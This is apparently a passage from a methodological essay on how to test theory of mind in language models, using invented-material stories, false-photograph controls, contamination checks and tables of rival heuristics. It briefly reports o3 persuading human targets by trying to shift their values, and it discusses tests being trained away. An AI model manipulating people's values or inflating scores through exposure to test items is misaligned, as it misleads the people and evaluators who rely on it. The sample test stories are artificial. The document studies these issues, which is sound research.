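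The design does exclude any rule that uses only the cues in the video. Both groups watched the same video, so such a rule predicts the same behaviour from both.

Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, were not persuaded that the apes needed a concept of seeing. They wrote out the reasoning the apes would need and deleted every step that mentions seeing. The remaining steps were that the cloth doesn't block the line between an ape and an object behind it, that it therefore doesn't block the line between the actor and the boxes, and that the actor will act accordingly. They think these steps are enough to predict what the actor will do. As a comparison, they imagine showing an ape an empty frame and then turning it edge-on, with a person on one side and a banana on the other. The ape could work out, without any concept of seeing, that nothing lies between the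 person and the banana.

Kano and colleagues conceded that a rule about unblocked lines of sight might explain their result. Lonardo and colleagues still consider such tests the best available, because cloth is opaque or transparent only to something looking at it from a certain position. On either account, the apes learned a property of the screen from their own experience and used it to predict someone else's behavior. The dispute is over how much of this counts as an understanding of seeing.

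### A curtain that is clear when cold

A language model has no eyes to look through a screen with, so a text version can't test whether it projects its own experience onto others. It can test whether the model applies a new fact about perception to a character. The story has to state the fact, and an invented material keeps the model from having met it before:

"Tovin is a cloth. When it is cold, anyone can see through it. When it is warm, nobody can. Ilan puts a ring in the box and stands behind a cold tovin curtain. Mara moves the ring from the box to the basket. Ilan comes out and wants the ring. Ilan will look for the ring in the"

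The right answer is "basket", because Ilan saw the move. A single story like this would be little better than the one about the transparent bag, since a model might connect "cold" or "see through" with one of the answers. The remedy is to vary both the rule and the temperature:

| Rule for tovin | Curtain in the story | Does Ilan see the move? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear when cold, opaque when warm | cold | yes | basket |
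| Clear when cold, opaque when warm | warm | no | box |
| Clear when warm, opaque when cold | cold | no | box |
| Clear when warm, opaque when cold | warm | yes | basket |

Predicting the answer requires both the rule and the temperature. A model that completes the familiar story answers "box" every time and gets two of four right. A model that gives the ring's actual location also gets two right. So does the revised absence rule, whether or not standing behind a curtain counts as being away, because Ilan stands there in all four versions.

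A model could still answer correctly by following a more complicated rule: find the curtain's temperature in the first lines, check whether the word beside it is "clear" or "opaque", and choose the location accordingly. This is the text counterpart of the rule about blocked lines. One way to test whether a model relies on this rule is to ask about other consequences of what Ilan saw. If he saw Mara take the ring, he will not be surprised to find the box empty, and he can say who moved the ring. A model that represents what Ilan saw can answer all of these questions from that one fact, while the rule only gives a location.

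### Checking that the model has understood the rule

A model may fail the tovin stories because it has lost track of which temperature makes the cloth clear. A separate question about the rule can check for this, as arithmetic in base nine illustrates. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base ten but 63 in base nine, where 7 + 5 makes one nine and three left over. Someone who writes 62 may not know what base nine is, or may know and have added in base ten out of habit. Asking which number follows 8 distinguishes these cases, because someone who knows base nine will answer 10. Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave language models counterfactual tasks of this general kind in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), though not to test mindreading.

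For tovin, the check could put a different character behind the curtain: "Rosa stands behind a warm tovin curtain. A cat walks past on the other side. Does Rosa see the cat?" This question should be in a separate prompt with the same rule, so that it doesn't give the model a hint for the main question.

The study with dogs by Lonardo and colleagues shows why it is useful to check whether subjects remember what they learned about new objects. The dogs explored two tunnels, one with a transparent screen inside and one with an opaque screen. Later, from a position where they couldn't see either screen, they heard an experimenter chopping food on the far side. Of the 32 dogs that went on to the main test, 23 first went to the tunnel that would let them see her, so as a group they remembered which screen was which. Yet when the experimenter gazed into a tunnel, the dogs followed her gaze no more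 often if its screen was transparent than if it was opaque. Without the memory check, forgetting the screens could have explained this result.

By the same reasoning, a model that gets 95% of the questions about Rosa right and 50% of those about Ilan understands the cloth but doesn't use that understanding to predict a search. If it gets 50% on both, the failure isn't evidence about mindreading in particular.

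Counting only the stories on which a model passes the check is risky. With two possible answers, a model that guesses passes half the time, and the discarded stories may be the hardest. It is safer to report scores on both the full set of stories and the filtered set.

### A world without eyes

Tovin changes what one material does, but people in the story still learn things by looking. A stranger world can also change how people learn things. Suppose nobody has eyes. Anyone touching the floor of a house can feel every object that moves in the house and where it stops, but can't feel objects at rest. Hammocks absorb the vibrations, so someone lying in one feels nothing. Ilan puts the ring in the box, and Mara later moves it to the basket.

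| Where Ilan is during the move | Mindreading | Revised absence rule |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, standing on the floor | basket | basket |
| In the room, lying in a hammock | box | basket |
| In the next room, standing on the floor | basket | box |
| In the next room, lying in a hammock | box | box |

The balanced passages didn't rule out the revised absence rule because, in those stories, being away always coincided with not knowing. In this world the two don't always coincide, since Ilan can be a metre from the ring and miss the move, or be behind a wall and notice it.

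A model could still pass by associating "hammock" with the start location, so the test needs a second world in which hammocks carry the vibrations and floors absorb them. A model that relies only on the hammock or only on the room gets four of the eight stories right. A model has to combine the law of the world with Ilan's position to get all eight right.

### Stories found by a search program

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a program that generates new plots by combining actions such as entering a room, moving an object, telling someone a fact in private, or watching in secret. The researchers programmed how each action changes the world and what each character believes, so the program can work out the right answers itself. On a sample of 100 questions, human answers agreed with the program's 99% of the time.

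ExploreToM doesn't pick plots at random. It extends a story three actions at a time and explores the most promising beginnings first, which are the ones with the lowest value of

f(story) = g(story) + h(story)

Here g is the tested model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and h is larger if the story seems unlikely to end up with the required number of people, rooms and important events. The search therefore favors stories whose questions the model gets wrong.

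The search found many stories that the models failed on. The stories came in 18 kinds. In results from December 2024, GPT-4o got 9% right on its worst kind, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got 0% right on its worst. Because the search kept stories that the model had failed on, these scores depend on how well the search works as well as how able the model is. In a mixed sample, GPT-4o got 61% right on stories that the search had found by testing GPT-4o, and 74% on stories that it had found by testing the open model Mixtral.

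Sclar and colleagues found that the models did worse on questions to which every character would give the same answer than on questions whose answer depends on which character one asks about. GPT-4o got 37% of the first kind right and 58% of the second, and the other two models showed the same pattern, so the failures were not mainly about conflicting beliefs. The researchers conclude that the models were poor at keeping track of the state of the world. A bias towards finding false beliefs might also contribute, because a model with that bias would answer incorrectly when the characters all share the same belief. Either way, a low score on these stories is weak evidence against mindreading in particular.

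A new plot doesn't automatically test mindreading. When Sclar and colleagues generated simple stories at random, at least 78% contained no question on which the characters' beliefs differed. Using a language model to turn the bare plots into natural prose also made the test easier. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, partly because the prose sometimes stated what a character knew.

### Can you open the window?

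Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, kept the world ordinary but broke a familiar link between words and actions. "Can you open the window?" is usually a request, and a model may have learned that someone then opens the window. In their simulations the handle is broken, and what varies is who knows this:

- If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open the window.
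- If only the listener knows, he should explain that it won't open.
- If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the listener should take the words as a real question about whether the window can still be opened.

Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 simulations, some of which used other indirect remarks or irony. The abstract refers to GPT-4, but they tested the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which had to choose the listener's next action from four options. Accuracy was low throughout, with no clear pattern across the conditions. They take this as support for the view that models rely on memorised associations.

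The lack of a pattern seems to count against that reading. A model that simply connected the question with opening the window would have done well when the listener didn't know about the handle and badly otherwise. In the first two conditions, the model received the listener's own memories, which are enough to choose the right action without considering the speaker, so poor results there suggest trouble with the task as a whole. A comparison between two conditions in which the listener knows about the handle and also knows whether the speaker does is more informative, because only the speaker's knowledge changes the answer. Scoring those two jointly would test whether the model uses the speaker's knowledge.

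In these simulations and in ExploreToM, characters learn things by seeing them or being told, as in the older tests, so a model can still draw on its training text about who notices what.

### Searching the training data

For a few models, such as OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and K2-V2, anyone can investigate whether a test is new to the model, because the developers publish the training data. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven and colleagues used this data to check whether the 192 passages were new to these models.

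The researchers searched the data from the later stages of training, where models learn to follow instructions and to reason, for exact copies of the passages and their questions. They found none in the 437,000 examples for OLMo 2 or the 3 million for OLMo 3. The pretraining data were too large to search this way, so they set aside sources that seemed unlikely to contain the passages, such as Wikipedia, code and academic papers. For pages collected from the open web, they looked up the dataset's known addresses in the crawl index. They found seven entries, but the crawler had saved only a version of each page that didn't show the passages.

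This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the battery, though the evidence is weaker for pretraining than for the later stages. The search would have missed a copy at an unknown address, a paraphrase or a translation. Academic papers sometimes print a sample passage, as this one does with the story about Ed's keys, but a few samples would not reveal all 192 passages.

Invented words would make the search easier. If "tovin" occurs nowhere else, searching for it finds any copy of the story that keeps the word, even if someone has rewritten every sentence.

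A search of this kind cannot detect a familiar plot. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that their passages closely follow the Sally and Anne format, and they suspect that the largest OLMo 2 model has learned that format and matches new stories to it. They suggest testing this by training a model on data with all the standard false-belief stories removed.

Outsiders can't search the data behind closed models at all, so they have to infer contamination from scores. A drop between a published test and a new one of the same design is suggestive, but the new stories may simply be harder. An older model whose training ended before the first test appeared can serve as a control:

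contamination effect = (published − new, later model) − (published − new, older model)

Suppose the later model scores 92% on the published stories and 74% on the new ones, while the older model scores 70% and 64%. The scores drop by 18 and 6 points, and the 12-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the later model gained from earlier exposure to the test. The estimate is rough because the models may also differ in how much harder stories lower their scores.

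### Training away a test

A test that was new when researchers first ran it may not stay new, because developers can train it away, as Hu and colleagues put it. Developers of closed models don't guarantee what happens to questions sent through their interfaces, so running a test may be enough to disclose it to them. Training away can make the same model, under the same name, look better from one month to the next, whereas ordinary contamination makes a new model look better than the last one.

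Hu and colleagues therefore recommend open models, which don't change once downloaded. They also argue that writing new items can't solve the problem. That is true in the long run, because no item stays new, but an item can still be informative the first time a researcher uses it. A program that writes new stories for every run makes it easy to test models on unused items.

The next worry would be that a model is trained on the program's output, and ExploreToM shows that such training can raise scores on other tests. Sclar and colleagues trained the small Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 examples from their generator. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, the set of short Sally-Anne stories, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which tests reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. On FANToM's long conversations, its score stayed near zero, perhaps because the training examples were much shorter.

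The trained model also did well on stories with more people and more events than any in its training, so it had not just stored answers. It may have learned a general way of tracking who knows what, which would count as mindreading however it was acquired, or it may have learned the fixed rules by which this generator updates beliefs. New plots from the same generator can't separate these two possibilities, because both give the right answer on all of them. The world without eyes could separate them, since the generator's rules about who witnesses what no longer hold there.

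### Strangeness has a cost

Invented words and laws of nature make a story harder in ways unrelated to belief. Hu and colleagues list unfamiliar vocabulary among the auxiliary demands that can make a model fail even if it has the ability being tested. The dogs tested by Lonardo and colleagues may likewise have failed because a person peering through a tunnel was unfamiliar to them. Yet the goggles test requires an unfamiliar barrier, because with a familiar one the animal could rely on rules it had already learned.

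A familiar version of each story helps to measure how much the invented cloth lowers a model's scores. A glass curtain can replace the clear tovin and a steel one the opaque tovin, with the rest of the text unchanged. Suppose a model's score on the belief question falls from 92% with glass and steel to 70% with tovin, while its score on the check about Rosa falls from 98% to 80%. Most of the 22-point drop then probably comes from trouble with the cloth, because the score on the check, which involves no false belief, also fell by 18 points. If the check score had stayed at 98%, the model would have handled tovin correctly but still made mistakes about Ilan. It might have relied on memorised stories in the familiar version, or it might have trouble keeping track of a new rule while working out a belief. Stating the consequence outright ("Ilan cannot see through the curtain") would help to distinguish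 these explanations. A model that only had trouble applying the new rule should recover, while one that relied on memorised stories should keep making mistakes as long as the rest of the story stays strange.

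## Matched questions that need no mindreading

The question about Rosa and the cat checks whether a model has understood tovin, but it is still about what somebody sees. A stricter control asks nothing about anyone's mental state and keeps whatever else makes a belief question hard. Suppose the wine is moved to the fridge while David is out, and a model answers that he thinks it is in the fridge. The model may have misjudged his belief, or it may have lost track of where the wine was before. Asking where the wine was at the start separates these explanations, because the answer doesn't depend on what David believes.

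A belief question and a matched question without a mind can give four results:

| Belief question | Matched question | What the result points to |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | Demands that both questions make, such as memory for the story |
| wrong | right | Something only the belief question needs, such as mindreading |
| right | right | Mindreading, or a general skill at tracking outdated information |
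| right | wrong | A shortcut that works only for belief questions, or a poorly matched control |

These readings assume that the two questions are equally hard in every other way, which is difficult to arrange.

### Where the wine was and who put it there

The simplest controls ask about plain facts and come from research on children. In *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, the experimenters ask where the object was in the beginning and where it is now. A child gets credit for the belief question only if both of these answers are right.

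Rivière, Jones and Trott did something similar with OLMo 2 13B in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They gave each of the 192 passages four new endings, which made 768 items. For the wine story the endings would read:

- "At the start of the story, David put the wine in the" (garage)
- "At the end of the story, the wine was in the" (fridge)
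- "The person who put the wine in the garage was" (David)
- "The person who moved the wine to the fridge was" (Marta)

Accuracy on the two questions about places and the question about who moved the wine generally rose earlier in training than accuracy on the belief questions, and it ended up higher. But the model could not correctly answer who first put the wine in the garage. Throughout pretraining it tended to give "Marta" a higher probability than "David". The researchers suspected the wording, since one question used "put" and the other "moved", but the bias remained when they rewrote both with "put".

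They call the model's picture of the story incoherent, since David's and Marta's beliefs differ partly because of who put the wine where. A model that always answers "Marta" would also name the mover correctly, so the bias weakens the evidence that OLMo followed the plot.

The bias may instead come from the wording. The passage ends with David wanting the wine, and a writer who has just mentioned David would be unlikely to call him "the person who put the wine in the garage", so the phrase suggests somebody else. Asking people to complete the same sentence would show how much the wording contributes.

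Success on the questions about places is also limited as evidence. A model can find where David put the wine by copying a word from one sentence. It has to combine several sentences and set aside the wine's present location to answer the belief question. This extra work could explain a gap in accuracy between the two questions, even if the model has no particular difficulty reasoning about beliefs.

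### A picture that is out of date

In the false-photograph task, the subject must also set aside an object's present location, but to answer a question about a picture instead of a person. Deborah Zaitchik devised the task for children and published it in 1990. Her thesis, *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989), describes the procedure. The puppet Bert put Rubber Duckie on a bed and took a photograph, and Ernie then put the duck back in the bathtub. The experimenter held up the photograph with its back to the child and asked, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?"

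In the photograph task, as in Maxi's story, an object moves, an outdated representation of its location remains, and the right answer differs from where the child knows the object is now. Three- and four-year-olds performed at chance, and only five-year-olds did better. Three-year-olds should have found the task easy if they failed belief questions only because they misunderstood minds.

In a second experiment, Zaitchik-Samet first asked four-year-olds where the object had been when the puppet took the picture and where it was now. She excluded the one child of 27 who didn't answer correctly. The others got 94% of the belief questions right but only 72% of the photograph questions. They had already recalled both locations, so forgetting can't explain their mistakes. She concluded that young children have trouble with representations in general, not just with beliefs.

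Other groups of children show the reverse pattern. According to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, autistic children, and deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, reliably pass the photograph task but struggle with false-belief tasks. Since each task is harder than the other for some children, the two probably don't depend on exactly the same abilities.

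One difference is that the photograph still correctly shows where the duck was when Bert pressed the button, while David's belief about where the wine is now is false. A closer match would be a list on the kitchen wall that is supposed to give the current place of every bottle. If Marta moves the wine and forgets to change the list, the list is wrong in the same way as David's belief.

Brain researchers already use written versions of these questions. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives a pair of stories about an ice cream van. In one, Julia sees the van set off for the lake but misses its turn towards the town hall, and the reader has to say where she will look for it. In the other, she photographs the van by a pond, it drives to the market place, and the reader has to say where it is in the picture. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and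 visual perspective taking* counts 15 imaging studies that compare these two kinds of story.

Researchers soon tried the comparison on language models. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (2023) used 16 photograph scenarios and 16 about people's mental states. Human readers got 86% and 87% right, so the two sets were about equally hard for people, and a large gap in a model's scores would need some other explanation. *Do conversational agents have a theory of mind?* (2023) gave ChatGPT false beliefs and false photographs in text form and found no difference in its performance. We would expect this result from a model that reads minds, but also from one that is good at tracking outdated information of any kind.

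The same contrast can be used to study a model's internals. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) borrow a procedure from brain imaging to look for units in a network whose activity differs between stories that require mindreading and control stories that don't. Using photograph stories as the control should exclude units that respond to any outdated record.

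### When a model passes both

A model that passes both tasks may well use the same mechanisms for both, but that alone doesn't count against mindreading. If the model represents where David thinks the wine is, and separately where a picture shows it, it still uses his belief to answer the question about him. The rival explanation is that the model follows a rule that ignores his belief, such as "for anyone or anything that missed the move, answer with the earlier place".

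The two come apart where people differ from pictures. Marta can phone David, but she can't phone a photograph. Schidelko and colleagues describe another useful variation, a "true photo" condition in which the camera takes the picture after the object has moved. Combining the two gives four versions of the wine story, in all of which David is out during the move:

| What happens | David thinks the wine is in the | In the picture the wine is in the |
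|---|---|---|
| Picture taken before the move, no phone call | garage | garage |
| Picture taken after the move, no phone call | garage | fridge |
| Picture taken before the move, Marta phones David | fridge | garage |
| Picture taken after the move, Marta phones David | fridge | fridge |

A model that treats David and the picture alike gets at least one answer wrong in each of the two middle rows. To get all eight right, a model has to treat news as changing what a person believes but not what a photograph shows. A pair of rules, one for people and one for pictures, could still produce all eight correct answers, but the rule for people would now have to cover both what happens while a person is away and what the person is told.

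### A hundred events and two kinds of question

The stories so far are short, so they demand little memory. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) presents StorySim, a program that generates long ones. Characters walk between rooms and see one another move only when they are in the same room. The researchers fix a few key events, and the program fills in the rest at random. For example, Bob might see Alice leave for room 3 but miss her later move to room 5. The question is where Bob thinks Alice is.

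For the comparison between beliefs and facts, the researchers used a harder version with three characters. Each story had 100 events, and there were three questions:

- Belief: where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- Fact about people: when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?
- Fact about objects: the same question about three things that an unnamed force moves from room to room.

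All three have the same answer. In a 2026 revision, Getachew and Saparov report results for GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models. Every model did far worse on the belief question than on the facts. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 differed by only nine percentage points on the belief question, although GPT-4 is much older. DeepSeek V4 Flash did better on stories about objects than on stories about people, but the other models did about equally well on both.

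This looks like the second row of the first table, a failure specific to beliefs, but the fact question includes part of the solution, which is to look for the moment when all three characters were together. A model answering the belief question has to work that out for itself, which is arguably part of mindreading. The belief question also has one "thinks" inside another, and the nesting itself may cause errors. A control could keep the nesting without involving anyone's beliefs. Suppose a board lists where everyone is, somebody photographs it, and somebody else later updates it. The question would be where Alice is according to the board in the photograph.

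The researchers also compute a "ToM Advantage" for each model:

ToM Advantage = (belief right, fact wrong) − (fact right, belief wrong)

The result was negative for every model, and the paper concludes that the score on facts sets an upper limit for the score on beliefs. The formula can't establish such a limit. Stories on which a model gets both questions right add equally to both totals, so the result is just the number of right belief answers minus the number of right fact answers. A model can still get the belief question right in a story where it gets the fact question wrong. GPT-5.4 did this in 10 of the 19 stories, out of 100, where it got the fact question wrong. The Qwen models never did.

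Twelve students averaged 96% on StorySim's belief questions, so the stories are clear enough to follow. The researchers analysed the mistakes made by GPT-4, DeepSeek's R1 and o3-mini, and found several causes. GPT-4 often answered that it lacked enough information, and R1 often reached its token limit while trying to reconstruct the events. Neither kind of failure is much evidence about mindreading.

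The most common definite wrong answer was the place where the characters first met. A model that answers this way has connected the right people but missed where one of them went next. o3-mini made this mistake far more often than the other two models in the three-character stories, although it was the best model tested on the simpler two-character stories. The researchers had expected models to take a different shortcut and name Alice's most recent location, but they found no significant evidence of this.

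The results also suggest that the models were familiar with the standard Sally-Anne story. GPT-4 and R1 both scored 100% on it, but 75% and 87%, respectively, on random StorySim stories of the same length (five events). Length can't explain the drop, but the random stories differ from the Sally-Anne story in plot as well as wording.

### More events or more changes of mind

A researcher can also keep the question the same and lengthen the story in two different ways. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game in which characters put objects into containers and walk in and out of the room. At the end, a teammate may have to name what a container holds. The model can give up half a point to tell the teammate, or pass. Telling is worthwhile only if the teammate would otherwise get it wrong, so the choice depends on what the teammate believes.

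Some of the longer stories had extra events that changed nobody's knowledge. Others had the same number of events as their controls but more changes in what somebody knew or believed. When models had to answer without reasoning first, the irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects, while the extra changes lowered accuracy. These results are for the recent models that could do the task. Models older than GPT-5 performed at chance unless they could reason first.

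Ackerman takes the result as a sign that the recent models were tracking what others knew. It is also evidence against the idea that length alone makes such stories hard. But one way to add a change of belief is to move the object away and back while the teammate is out, which also gives the model more moves to follow. Moving the object just as often while the teammate watches would show how much of the drop comes from tracking the object.

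Models that reasoned before answering were also affected by the irrelevant events. The additional text seemed to give them more chances to make reasoning errors.

### Telling the persuader what the target thinks

Another control keeps a character's mental state in the task but tells the model what that state is. A model that still fails has trouble with some other part of the task, while one that fails only without this information has trouble working out the mental state or keeping track of it.

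Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a persuasion game on this principle. Each of three proposals affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target doesn't know four of them and at first prefers C. Learning two of the missing facts would make A look best to the target, but learning the other two as well would make B look best.

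The persuader therefore has to disclose the right two facts and withhold the other two. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask in the "hidden" condition.

A persuader who discloses n facts at random, with repeats allowed, succeeds with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracketed term is the chance of including both helpful ones, given that both harmful ones are left out. The product peaks at about 7.5% for six disclosures.

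The researchers ran three experiments with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. In the first, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best proposal based on the facts it had. In the second, people played the target with values the researchers assigned them. In the third, the targets used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

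| Target | o3, told | People, told | o3, must find out | People, must find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 22% | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 66% | 35% | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 54% | 43% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 chose facts very well when it knew the target's mind, but no better than chance when it had to find out. In the first version of their paper, Moore, Overmark and colleagues (2026) called this "below chance", but 6% isn't reliably lower than the 10% baseline they had set. In an earlier study with the same game, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), people did about equally well in both conditions, so their main difficulty was probably working out which facts to disclose.

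The conversations are consistent with this. When they had to find out what the target knew or wanted, people asked 6.1 questions about it per game and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. Moore and colleagues think people build a model of what causes the target's choices, whereas o3 relies on learned associations.

They concede that o3 might have had trouble with planning over several steps, with memory, or with a target that never helps. A version of the task without a mind could test this. The researcher would describe the target as scoring software with hidden weights and missing entries, which the persuader can look up one at a time before deciding what to enter. The target in the first experiment was already a program, so only its description and the wording of its replies would have to change. If o3 failed here too, its problem would be planning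 a search. If it succeeded, the problem would involve treating the target as someone who knows and wants things.

### Why persuading people did not settle it

o3 no longer failed with human targets when it had to find out what they knew and wanted. It persuaded 51% of those with assigned values and asked only 0.4 questions per game. One could take this as proof that it understood them after all.

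To check, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program from the first experiment would have chosen after the same conversations. It would have picked the persuader's proposal in only 2% of them. So o3 mostly persuaded people by some means other than giving them the two facts the game was built around.

A persuader could also win in other ways. People volunteered what they knew and wanted, which the program never did. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while a person could switch to please the persuader without choosing one that looked worse. o3 also seems to have tried to change people's values, for example by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. People almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, so they were not simply careless.

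The same calculation gives 2% for human persuaders too, although people scored 29% against the real program. They evidently could find out what a target knew and wanted, but had less need to when the target was a person. So neither a low score on this measure nor success with people shows whether a persuader can mindread.

The results with people are also less precise. In the second experiment, the researchers had to drop 182 of 413 games because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. In the third, o3's 94% is based on 18 games. The model's lead over people was statistically reliable only when it was told what the target knew and wanted.

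In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) ask a model to give simulated characters certain beliefs by moving the characters and objects between rooms, so rhetoric can't help it. The model doesn't need to question the characters either, because they do nothing on their own and it can work out what each has seen. GPT-5 achieved about 80% of its goals and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. All the models, like the people, did better on goals about plain facts than on goals about beliefs.

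That is better evidence than winning an argument, but a model can reach the simplest goals by a shortcut. To make Olivia wrong about where the coffee machine is, the model only has to show her the machine, send her out and move it, which it can work out from the revised absence rule. Goals about what one character thinks another believes are harder to reach this way, and Slater and colleagues found that the newer models did about as well on them as on the simpler belief goals.

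## Stating each explanation's predictions before the test

Whether a good score rules out a heuristic depends on what the heuristic predicts for the exact stories in the test. It is best to work out the predictions before seeing any answers, because afterwards it is easy to find a version of either the mindreading or the heuristic explanation that fits. The simplest way to set out the predictions is in a table with a row for each version of a story and a column for each explanation.

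### A table for one story

In the story about the wine, David puts the wine in the garage, Marta moves it to the fridge, and David comes home and wants it. The story mentions the garage first and the fridge last, and David goes out at some point in every version. The test sentence is "David looks for the wine in the" unless the table gives another. The columns after mindreading stand for these rules:

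- Start: name the start location, as the first-mention rule and the familiar-story rule both do here.
- End: name the end location, as the last-mention rule and reporting the facts both do here.
- Absence: name the garage if David goes out at any point.
- Revised absence: name the garage if David was out during the move, and otherwise the fridge.
- Access: assume that David will go wrong unless he can see the wine or someone has told him where it is (perceptual access reasoning).
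- "Thinks": after "thinks", name the place where the wine is not, and otherwise the place where it is.

Bold marks the answers that differ from mindreading.

| Version | Mindreading | Start | End | Absence | Revised absence | Access | "Thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David misses the move | garage | garage | **fridge** | garage | garage | garage | **fridge** |
| David watches the move, then goes out | fridge | **garage** | fridge | **garage** | fridge | **garage** | fridge |
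| David misses the move, but Marta phones to tell him | fridge | **garage** | fridge | **garage** | **garage** | fridge | fridge |
| David misses the move, but the fridge has a glass door and he is standing in front of it | fridge | **garage** | fridge | **garage** | **garage** | fridge | fridge |
| David misses the move, and there is also an empty cellar | garage | garage | **fridge** | garage | garage | **garage or cellar** | **fridge** |
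| David misses the move; "David thinks the wine is in the" | garage | garage | **fridge** | garage | garage | garage | garage |
| David watches the move, then goes out; "David thinks the wine is in the" | fridge | **garage** | fridge | **garage** | fridge | **garage** | **garage** |

No single row excludes all six rules, and the standard false-belief story in the first row excludes only two. Together, the first three rows exclude all six, because every rule gets at least one of them wrong. A model that strictly followed any one of these rules would therefore fail under joint scoring.

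The glass door has bold cells in the same columns as the phone call, so it adds nothing against these six rules. It also requires the model to work out what David can see. The phone call is the better choice unless someone proposes a rule with an exception for being told.

The "Start" and "Absence" columns are identical because David goes out in every version. If a model's answers matched them, we could not tell which rule it was following. A version in which David stays at home and watches would distinguish the two rules, because the absence rule would then give "fridge". Mentioning the fridge first would distinguish the first-mention rule from the familiar-story rule.

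Filling in the cells also exposes vague explanations. The familiar-story rule predicts "garage" if the text is close enough to a well-known story, but nobody has said how close. If a phone call makes the story different enough, the rule predicts nothing for the third row, so no answer there can count against it.

### What eleven answers out of twelve are worth

Models make slips, so each cell really needs a probability. Suppose that mindreading and the revised absence rule each give their predicted answer a probability of 0.95. In the first row both predict "garage", so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1 and the answers can't separate them. In the row with the phone call, mindreading gives "fridge" a probability of 0.95 and the rule gives it 0.05. If a model answers "fridge" to 11 of 12 stories with a phone call, the ratio is

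(0.95/0.05)¹¹ × (0.05/0.95) = 19¹⁰ ≈ 6.1 × 10¹²

Someone who started out thinking the rule a million times more likely than mindreading would end up thinking mindreading six million times more likely than the rule. Twelve short stories shouldn't change anyone's belief that much. The mistake is multiplying the twelve ratios as though the answers were independent.

Suppose the twelve stories come from one template, with new names and rooms but the same sentences. A model that follows the rule answers "fridge" by mistake 5% of the time. If the mistakes have causes that vary from version to version, the multiplication is correct. But the cause may be in the template, for instance a sentence about the call that happens to end with the new location, and then all twelve versions share it. Let 5% be the chance that a template has such a flaw, and suppose that a flawed template leads the rule-following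 model to "fridge" as reliably as mindreading would. Ignoring other slips, we get

p(11 of 12 | rule) = 0.05 × p(11 of 12 | mindreading)

The ratio is now 1/0.05 = 20, which is no more than a single story would give. Twelve different templates would give a ratio closer to the earlier huge one, but only if their flaws were unrelated, and twelve stories that all rely on a phone call may well share a flaw.

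This is why it matters that the 192 passages from 2022 come from only 12 scenarios. Similarly, in Ackerman's game about telling a teammate what a container holds, each model played 26 scenarios ten times each, with different objects and containers. The error bars on the accuracy scores come from a formula for independent trials, so they are probably too narrow for conclusions about new scenarios. Asking a model the same question ten times also measures only how much its answers vary on that story, not how it would do on another.

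### Rivals with a part missing

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), Muchovej, Royka and colleagues turned the competing explanations into programs that give an answer for every item. In their stories, Jason stands in one corner of a room next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away in the opposite corner. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The model has to say which container he will open.

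Each of the two containers has three possible contents, so there are nine combinations of contents and, likewise, nine combinations of beliefs. With three combinations of likes, this gives 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 stories. The researchers gave all of them to GPT-4o and recorded the probabilities of "box" and "basket".

The full rival program combines what Jason wants, what he believes and the cost of walking. A simpler one leaves out his beliefs, and the simplest uses only the cost of walking, so it always predicts the box.

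Always predicting "box" matches the full program on 85% of the stories. Jason has a reason to cross the room to the basket only if he likes just one fruit, thinks the box holds only the other, and thinks the basket holds some of the one he likes. For each of the two single preferences, two of the nine belief combinations meet these conditions. Each can occur with any of the nine possible contents, so the right answer is "basket" in 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 of the 243 stories, or 15%. The real contents don't affect what Jason does, so these 36 stories cover only four situations, each in nine versions. A program that used the real contents instead of Jason's beliefs would match the full program on 187 stories (77%), fewer than always predicting "box" does.

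GPT-4o's answers matched the full program's most closely. The model sometimes correctly predicted that Jason would cross the room, so it wasn't just naming the nearer container.

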